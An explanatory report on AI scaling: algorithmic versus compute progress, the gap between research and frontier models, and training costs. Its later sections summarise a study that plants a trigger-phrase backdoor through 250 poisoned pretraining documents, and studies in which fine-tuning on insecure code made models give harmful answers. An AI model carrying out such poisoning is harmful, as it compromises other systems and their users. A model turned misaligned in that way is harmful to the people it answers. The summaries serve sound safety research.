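Kaplan and the 2024 paper disagree partly because they cover different years. The paper ends in 2023, after developers had spent several years multiplying the size of their models, while Kaplan was writing about the years since. Epoch AI itself estimated that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of at most 1.6 times a year. Even at the 2024 paper's rate of algorithmic progress, scale would then explain less than a third of the growth in effective compute for the most capable models. Kaplan is probably right about this period, and the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve supports this. The period may have ended in 2026, when OpenAI made its largest training run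 and its loss fell steeply.

The two sides also measure different outcomes. Ho's group studied what lowered the loss of pretrained models. Kaplan's claim is about capabilities, which include the gains from reinforcement learning and, unless evaluators hold it fixed, from longer reasoning. A method that turns GPT-4o into o3 is a large algorithmic advance by Kaplan's measure but almost none by that of Ho's group. Kaplan also knows Anthropic's models best, and Anthropic says it reached the frontier with comparatively little training compute. A company that trains efficiently will get more of its progress from better methods than the field as a whole does.

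Some gains require both more compute and a better algorithm, and the credit each receives depends on which change is counted first. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a developer moves from a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP to a mixture of experts at 10²⁵ FLOP, and effective compute rises 400,000-fold. If the developer scales up first, scale contributes a factor of 100,000 and the design a factor of 4. If the design changes first, it contributes a factor of 1.1 and scale contributes 364,000. Averaging over the orders, as Ho and colleagues did, gives a definite answer but does not make the causes separable. If the MIT results are right, these joint gains made up most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023.

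Finally, "scale" can mean the compute used in the final training run or all the compute a company has. Kaplan attributed recent gains to algorithms and in the same article called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent because finding better algorithms takes thousands of experiments, which use compute. A company could double its computing capacity, use the added capacity for research, and train its next model with the same FLOP as the last. The improvement would then come entirely from algorithms under the first meaning of scale, but would be a result of scale under the second.

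More outside estimates will not settle how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods, because an error in a model's estimated compute carries over to its estimated efficiency. Overestimating a recent model's compute by a factor of four makes its developer seem four times less efficient than it is. The laboratories could settle most of the question with measurements that Raschka and Davidson have asked for in different forms. OpenAI could add the training compute to each point on its loss curve. It could also run its 2026 pretraining recipe with the compute it used for GPT-4. A loss near 0.91 would mean that scale explains nearly all of the later improvement, while a loss near that of GPT-6.2 Astra would mean that better methods do. Extending the GPT-4 recipe's scaling curve to the compute of the 2026 models would show how much of the gain appears only at large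 scale.

For finished models, the same comparison would require scores on a common set of benchmarks at several fixed levels of test-time compute, and the amount of compute used in post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have most of these numbers already, because developers usually test a new method on a series of smaller runs before a large one.

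## How far research models are from frontier systems, and which findings hold across the gap

Most researchers outside the leading laboratories work with models far smaller than frontier systems. The gap can be measured as a ratio of parameters, a ratio of training compute, or the number of months since frontier systems were as capable as the research model is now. The same model can trail by a factor of a hundred on one measure and by a few weeks on another.

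### The parameter gap of 2022

For a few years after GPT-3, language models came in two sizes. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found many below 20 billion parameters, many above 70 billion, and hardly any in between. They had collected the parameter counts of 238 notable machine learning models, 71 of them language models, and fitted trend lines to several groups:

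| Models | Number | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months |
| All, 2018 to 2022 | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months |
| Below the gap, 2018 to 2022 | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| Above the gap, 2018 to 2022 | 27 | no clear trend | none |

The combined line rises 0.9 orders of magnitude, or eightfold, a year. Models below the gap grew only about threefold a year, and those above it showed no growth. The combined line is steeper than either group's trend partly because a new group of very large models appeared in 2020.

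To check whether the gap could be a coincidence, the researchers assumed steady exponential growth with random scatter, generated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same release dates, and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000 for all models and 2 per cent for language models alone. The language-only test is fairer because few other kinds of model had close to 20 billion parameters, and it leaves a small chance that the gap was a coincidence.

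Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations, one of which concerns memory. In 2022, a server with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to be split across servers, which took a lot of engineering and relied on slower connections. A developer who had done that one-time work had little reason to stop at 30 billion parameters.

The other explanation, suggested by Villalobos and colleagues, is that researchers try to build the cheapest model that can beat existing ones. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any language model before it, so those who wanted to beat it would have built something at least as large, and the rest would have kept their models small. Most models above the gap did set records in generating English or Chinese text. Those below it were more often notable for a new method or for work in another language.

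Both explanations have weaknesses. The developers who corresponded with the researchers did not name the server limit as a major factor, and no gap followed Word2vec, an earlier model that was also ten times larger than its predecessors. The researchers also considered unequal budgets, but Google and Microsoft had published models below the gap, and budgets could not explain why large companies built none within it.

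Villalobos's group expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. Falcon-40B, MPT-30B and Yi-34B all appeared in 2023. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models that can run on a single gaming card has about 20 entries between 20 and 33 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 32B is in the same range. Memory limits may have helped create the gap, and they probably helped fill it too. EleutherAI, a research collective, told Villalobos's group that it had stopped at 20 billion parameters so that its model would fit on one chip. At four bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold.

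Outsiders cannot repeat the 2022 analysis for today's largest models because the developers do not publish parameter counts. Any current comparison with the frontier has to use training compute or capability.

### Who can train what

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined who had trained 650 notable models. They counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter by training compute for its time. University laboratories produced about 65 per cent of large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone produced about 81 per cent. Companies trained 16 of that year's 23 models with more than a billion parameters, and universities alone trained one.

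The hardware gap between industry and academia was smaller in everyday work than in the largest projects. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Besiroglu's group attributes the gap to funding, companies' own data centres, and the specialist engineers that large training runs need. University researchers also have less reason to spend heavily on small improvements in a well-explored field.

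Many academics turned to studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that companies would release less over time, leaving outsiders unable to examine the most influential models. They recommended public computing for research that companies neglect, such as research on safety and how models work internally.

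*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of the computing resources available to 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Typically, a researcher could use between one and eight chips for a few days at a time, or for weeks at the better-equipped institutions. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for renting computing power, and 41 per cent said their cluster could not run one job across several servers. Seventeen per cent reported pretraining models with under a billion parameters. The sample is small, and the team recruited respondents through social media and Slack channels, so it may not be representative.

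Four Nvidia A100 chips running for a week at 40 per cent utilization perform about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. This compute is about one three-millionth of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra.

Better software helps somewhat. EleutherAI originally trained the billion-parameter Pythia-1B on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues tested combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques and found a way to train it on four A100s in 18 days, reducing the total from 192 chip-days to 72. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would still take 77 days on eight A100s. A nearly threefold reduction brings some experiments within reach of a university group, but it is tiny compared with a factor of three million.

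AI companies' computing power has grown quickly since 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Some of that computing power serves OpenAI's users, so the total overstates what any researcher there can use for an experiment.

Public computing can narrow the gap but not close it. One respondent to the 2024 survey expected Switzerland's universities to share access to 10,000 H100s. If all of those chips were used to train one model for three months at 40 per cent utilization, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the estimate for GPT-4 but about a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Other research projects in the country that needed the chips would have to wait until the training run ended.

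### Fully open models as reference points

Fully open models are the best reference points for research because outsiders can inspect their data and training code as well as their parameters. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a fully open family from 2023, takes 32 days on eight H100s, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. At 40 per cent utilization, that is about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4, released the same year, took about 2,000 times as much. In 2025, Olmo 3 32B took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, took an estimated nearly 500 times as much.

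By this comparison, the leading fully open models kept up with the frontier's growth, but two pairs are weak evidence of a trend, especially since Pythia also had a larger version, with 12 billion parameters. Such a ratio is also only meaningful with a date, because it can change quickly. Less than a year after Olmo 3's release, the frontier had moved from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, and the ratio had risen to about 850.

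Neither model is an example of what a university group can train from scratch. At the speed of four A100s, training Olmo 3 32B would take about 70 years. Most academics can study or fine-tune it only because the Allen Institute for AI had the compute to pretrain it.

### The gap in months of capability

The gap looks much smaller when measured by capability. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model on its capability index and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had been no better. Open-weight models are a wider group than research models, and companies train most of the good ones, but the best of them are the most capable models that outsiders can study directly.

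Others have used narrower tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, so developers cannot see the questions. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute compared the ability of open and closed models to carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists its own cyber comparison and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

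| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Models that run on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | undated | 8 to 10 months |
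| Open-weight models, cyber (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag depend on a lenient rule. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leading model in at least 5 per cent of the resampled versions of the index. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

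The difference in scores, converted to time, suggests a similar figure. On average, the best open model was 8 points below the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. For October 2025, Epoch AI reported a lag of three months, but the 7-point difference it gave converts to six. Six or seven months is probably a better summary of the general lag than three or four.

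Even that estimate of the gap may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Its index also leaves out closed models that companies have not released. The private benchmark results in *How far behind are open models?* also suggest a longer gap.

Models that run on a gaming card are further behind, but by less than their size would suggest. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with 31 billion total parameters in July 2025. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 52 for o1, which had been OpenAI's best model less than eight months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, it scored lower than o1, at 71 per cent against 75.

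### One comparison, three answers

Three models from the middle of 2025 show how much the answer depends on the unit. The figures come from Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version (July 2025) | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | about 1 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
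| Grok 4 (July 2025) | not published | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training compute as Qwen3-235B but scored only 1.6 points higher. At 14 points a year, that difference is about six weeks of progress. How far Qwen3-235B is behind the frontier therefore depends heavily on whether the gap is measured in compute or in score.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has more than four times as many parameters as the other Qwen model, also from Alibaba, and took about three times as much compute to train, but its score is slightly lower. Post-training probably explains this, because Alibaba had trained the smaller model to reason at length before answering but tested a version of Qwen3-Max that does not.

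Epoch AI labels its estimate of Grok 4's training compute "Speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction, so the true ratio to Qwen3-235B's compute could be anywhere from 3 to 3,000. The intervals around the scores are about ten points wide for Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B and nearly twenty for Qwen3-Max, so any of the three could be the most capable.

### Why the lag can shrink while the compute ratio grows

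As of July 2024, the largest known training run, Gemini Ultra, had used about 1.3 times as much compute as Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. As of January 2026, Grok 4 had used 86 times as much as the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier grew much less. It averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and then rose to four.

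The two can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a follower has R times less training compute than the leader but equally good methods. Frontier compute grows by a factor g each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor h each year. The leader's effective compute then grows by g × h a year, so the leader was at the follower's present level L years ago, where

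L = ln R / ln(g × h)

If the leader has 100 times the follower's compute (R = 100), compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold a year, the lag is 21 months. If R doubled to 200 but methods improved sixfold a year, the lag would fall to 19 months, because the leader would have taken less time to advance from the follower's current level to its own.

The formula gives longer lags than anyone has measured, so something else must help the followers. One factor is that the most capable closed models are often not the largest. If the best ones of early 2026 used about 10²⁶ FLOP in training, as Anthropic's statement about its own models suggests, they used about 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, instead of 86 times. The formula then gives a lag of 10 to 13 months, fairly close to the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks.

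Developers behind the frontier can also train their models on answers from stronger ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's 33-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, further trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. It scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version of the same size. Such training shortens the lag in months but does not change the compute ratio much.

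The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by about five- to tenfold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025), because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A small budget can therefore buy last year's frontier performance fairly soon, but it is not enough to train the next frontier model. The compute ratio is the relevant measure of who can do that.

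### A finding that held at every size tested

A research model that matches an older frontier system on benchmarks may still behave differently from a current frontier system, so researchers have tested some effects at several model sizes. One of the clearest results is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden behaviour. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because the attacker would need far more documents.

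Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise. The team used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

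The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller percentage. The number of examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team used fine-tuning to give Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo a different hidden behaviour.

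The tested range is wide for an academic experiment. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the 13-billion-parameter run took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 470 times as much as the smallest model used on its standard 12 billion tokens. But the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 46,000 times as high as for the 13-billion-parameter run. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant up to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attacker's text would be one token in 79 million, but no one has shown that so small a share would work.

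Two other differences may matter more than size. Souly and colleagues trained half of their models on about 20 tokens per parameter and none on more than about 40, while developers now often use hundreds. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened it. There is good evidence that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure of the threat in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could compromise a finished frontier model.

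### A finding that changed with scale

Small models can give a misleading picture of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this with GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models from four families.

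They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then compared how well aligned the two versions' answers were on 240 prompts. Any fine-tuning can harm a model's behaviour, so they used the secure version as the baseline. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of examples.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed, and the rest, which had 4 to 120 billion parameters, did not show it. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. A team that tested only models below 70 billion parameters could easily have concluded that open-weight models are not susceptible.

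Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion total parameters, but this depends on which parameters one counts. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters on each token, fewer than the 70 billion of Llama 3.1 70B, which showed the effect with only one seed. Training compute does not separate the models either. Epoch AI puts Qwen3-235B at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10²⁴, yet gpt-oss-120b showed no effect. The size of GPT-4o is also only an outside estimate by Erdil.

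With so few large models, the difference may come from something other than size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it, even after controlling for size. The length of training matters too. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe after 8 of 40 training steps, and in the one run where the smaller Qwen3-30B-Base became unsafe, it was safe until step 32. Perhaps some of the unaffected models would also have become unsafe with more steps, but the study did not test this.

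The threshold also depends on the training data. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on insecure code, but a rate of about 42 per cent when they trained it on harmful medical advice. The 8-billion-parameter version reached at most 9 per cent on the medical data. The effect was stronger in the larger model but still appeared well below 200 billion parameters.

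Earlier studies of small models had found different patterns. Dickson and colleagues tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a weak tendency for larger ones to be less misaligned, though it was not statistically significant. Rim and colleagues found that mixtures of experts were less vulnerable than dense models to harm from fine-tuning, but the two models with consistent emergent misalignment in the larger study are both mixtures of experts. The studies used different tests, so the earlier findings do not strictly contradict the later result, but a trend over a narrow range of sizes poorly predicted the results at larger sizes.

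### Small models as test beds

The strongest argument for small models is that researchers have enough compute to repeat experiments on them and change one thing at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, they might have found this sooner.

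*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their large models. Outsiders could then use something close to the real system to develop methods for studying and aligning models. This would remove one source of doubt, since a small Olmo differs from a closed model in data and training as well as in size. But only the laboratory, or someone else with access to the large model, could check whether a method that works on the analog also works on the full model.

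Some small experiments fail because they try too few combinations of training settings, rather than because the models are too small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied why scaling laws fitted to very small models have been unreliable. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with hundreds of combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and tested the resulting law on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations per size, they found no law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

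Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would find a good combination 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger one. The smaller model would need 16 tries to match that. A researcher who gives every size the same few tries will underrate the small models and may mistake the effect of bad settings for an effect of scale.

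These models are cheap to train. The smallest take less than an hour on one chip, so a university group can afford hundreds of them. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to study whether a transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each main block of a layer, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that normalizing first works better as models grow, the same conclusion developers had reached at much greater expense.

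They still advise against using small runs to predict an exact loss at large scale, because small errors compound. A comparison of two designs can be correct despite an error that would make a numerical forecast useless, as long as the error affects both about equally. Their method also assumes the training data stays the same, and they expect research on data to need other techniques.

Better tuning cannot help when a small model lacks the ability being tested. Developers routinely use small runs to choose data and settings for large ones, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks models score no better than chance until they are trained with a great deal of compute. Two training methods could therefore produce identical scores on a small model and very different ones on a large model. Similarly, in safety research, a test of whether a model hides its intentions from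 a monitor means little if the model is too weak to plan anything that needs hiding. Small experiments also underestimate some methods, such as the transformer, that save more compute in larger runs.

How far a finding carries over to larger models therefore depends on the kind of finding. The poisoning result is about a simple behaviour that even the smallest model could learn, and the effect's strength hardly changed over a 470-fold range of compute, so it is reasonable to expect the same in a somewhat larger model. Emergent misalignment was absent or inconsistent in the smaller models, so its absence there was no reason to expect larger models to be free of it.

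### What to report about the tested range

Readers can't judge how far a result might extend if a paper gives only a parameter range. A paper should give total and active parameters, training tokens and training compute for its smallest and largest models, and name a frontier system of the time for comparison. The conclusions about emergent misalignment, for example, depend on whether model size is measured in total or active parameters, and readers can notice this only if they have both.

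A paper that compares model sizes should give the result and the number of repeated runs at each size. Reporting only that "we tested models from 4 to 671 billion parameters" doesn't show whether an effect grew steadily with size or appeared only in the largest models. A paper that reports no effect in small models should show that they could perform the underlying task, and any paper that compares sizes should report how much tuning each size received.

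Even careful papers can be unclear about the range of model sizes they cover. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* lists its smallest model as 8 billion parameters in the abstract but reports results for models as small as 4 billion. Including the smaller models widens the range from 84-fold to 168-fold but doesn't affect the results for models above 200 billion parameters.

Authors can say in one sentence which model sizes their findings cover. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether one model can use another's internal states, says that it covered open-weight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and that its findings have not been tested on frontier models. Adding the largest model's training compute would show later readers how far that model was from the frontier at the time.

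## From training compute to training cost

Two training runs with the same compute can differ severalfold in cost, depending on the chips, how well the developer uses them, and whether it rents or owns them. Published cost figures also differ in how much of the developer's work they include. Comparing costs across years therefore requires more information than comparing training compute.

### From operations to dollars

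Converting compute to money reverses the hardware method of estimating compute. A chip's peak speed times its utilization gives the operations it completes per second, so

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second, at 40 per cent utilization. It needs

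10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, roughly the usual rental price in 2024 according to Epoch AI, the run costs about $140 million.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges for price and utilization come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which applied them to the H800.

| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Cost |
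|---|---|---|
| None | 70 million | $140 million |
| Price of $1.50 an hour | 70 million | $105 million |
| Price of $3 an hour | 70 million | $210 million |
| Utilization of 35 per cent | 80 million | $160 million |
| Utilization of 15 per cent | 187 million | $375 million |
| A fifth of the operations at 10 per cent utilization | 112 million | $225 million |
| Three times the compute | 211 million | $420 million |
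| Ten times the compute | 702 million | $1.4 billion |

If the developer has published a model's training compute, the uncertainty in the cost estimate comes about equally from utilization and price, since each varies by roughly a factor of two. For a closed model, most of the uncertainty comes from the compute estimate, which can be off by a factor of three or even ten.

The row with mixed utilization shows the effect of reinforcement learning. Generating the model's answers uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage. If reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the operations and runs at 10 per cent utilization, it accounts for half of the chip-hours and cost. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore spend more without raising its FLOP count.

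Outsiders sometimes know more about the chips used to train a model than about the number of operations, so they estimate the cost from the chips instead. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost ranges from $130 million using all three low values to $1.2 billion using all three high values.

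### Renting, owning and buying

A rental price covers the cloud provider's hardware, electricity, buildings and profit. A company that owns its chips pays for them in advance and can reuse them after a training run, so an analyst has to decide how much of the purchase price to count toward one model's cost.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each run for the value its chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip then keeps 72 per cent of its value after one year. The hardware cost of a run is approximately

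value at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that cost by 1.66, and the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. A year later this hardware was worth $22,200, and an hour of its use cost about 82 cents, plus electricity.

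On average, rental prices gave costs twice as high as this method. Cottier and colleagues prefer their own method for frontier models, because large developers either own their chips or negotiate private discounts. They could check it against only two models whose developers had published both the computing resources and the cost:

| Model | Value lost plus energy | Rental price | Cost from the developers' records |
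|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | about $1.2 million |
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |

BLOOM's actual cost lies between the two estimates, and OPT's is above both. The BLOOM figure is inferred from the roughly 3 million its developers reported for the whole project and the final run's 37 per cent share of the project's energy. Two models from 2022 aren't enough to determine which method is better for frontier systems. For models trained on Nvidia's chips, the researchers give an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 4 times their central estimate, mostly because the number of chip-hours is uncertain.

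For GPT-4, they arrived at three very different costs:

| What is counted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware value lost in the final training run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Hardware value lost over the whole development of the model | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

The $800 million matters to a company that wants to enter the field without renting chips. It is twenty times the cost of the run because the chips kept most of their value and could be used for other work afterward.

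Today's purchase costs are much larger. A data centre with one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would have cost about $72 billion to build and equip at that price. It rents nearly all of its capacity, and it spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI.

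### Staff and energy

A FLOP count doesn't include staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from the number of contributors each developer listed, an assumed share of working time, and typical pay. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 per cent, and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Excluding equity, which makes up much of the pay, staff costs fall to 19 to 33 per cent of the total.

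Staff made up about the same share of the cost for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, but hardware costs rose even faster. The estimated staff share is highest for Gemini Ultra, but that estimate is probably too high because many of the 941 contributors Google listed may have done very little on the model.

Epoch AI found from company accounts that research compute was the largest expense at Anthropic in 2025, at 42 per cent of all spending, and at two Chinese developers in parts of that year, at 45 per cent for MiniMax and 59 per cent for Z.ai. Staff accounted for 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. The staff figures include sales and office workers, so they aren't comparable with the shares for single models, but at all three companies counting only compute would leave out a large part of the cost.

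### Growth rates and the billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute at release. They found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, the growth rate was 2.5-fold a year. The rate rose to about threefold when they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, which Google doesn't sell and whose cost they had to estimate.

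If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The researchers accordingly forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about a billion dollars by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April 2024 that a single training run that year would cost close to a billion dollars. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, is well under half of that.

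With the start of 2027 a few weeks away, the forecast looks roughly right. The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $1.3 billion at the rates in the example above. But the forecast was for hardware value and energy, which average about half the rental price, so the comparable figure is around $660 million. OpenAI also probably used newer chips that do more work per dollar, which would lower the cost further. The forecast was therefore probably somewhat early, though the estimate of Astra's compute is too uncertain to be sure.

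The forecast was also for the most expensive model, and other models reached the frontier for much less. Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost less than $140 million at the same rates.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold. Cost grows more slowly because each dollar buys more computation every year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 16,000, while 3.5-fold annual growth multiplies cost by about 1,800.

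The 3.5-fold annual rate predicts individual records poorly. Increasing GPT-4's $40 million cost at that rate gives $3.2 billion by September 2026, far above either figure for Astra. Record training compute has grown only about threefold a year since GPT-4, so the cost of the record-setting run has also grown more slowly.

Chips also don't get cheaper at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Rental prices depend on demand too, and Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 they had risen about 30 per cent that year. An increase from $2 to $2.60 an hour would raise the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run from $140 million to $183 million, with no change in the chips or the model.

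### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 became famous as evidence that a frontier model could be very cheap. The company had multiplied the chip-hours of each training stage by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, as set out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
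| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is believable. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so finishing it in 2.664 million hours means the chips ran at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict a similar figure of 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed a price of little more than a dollar an hour.

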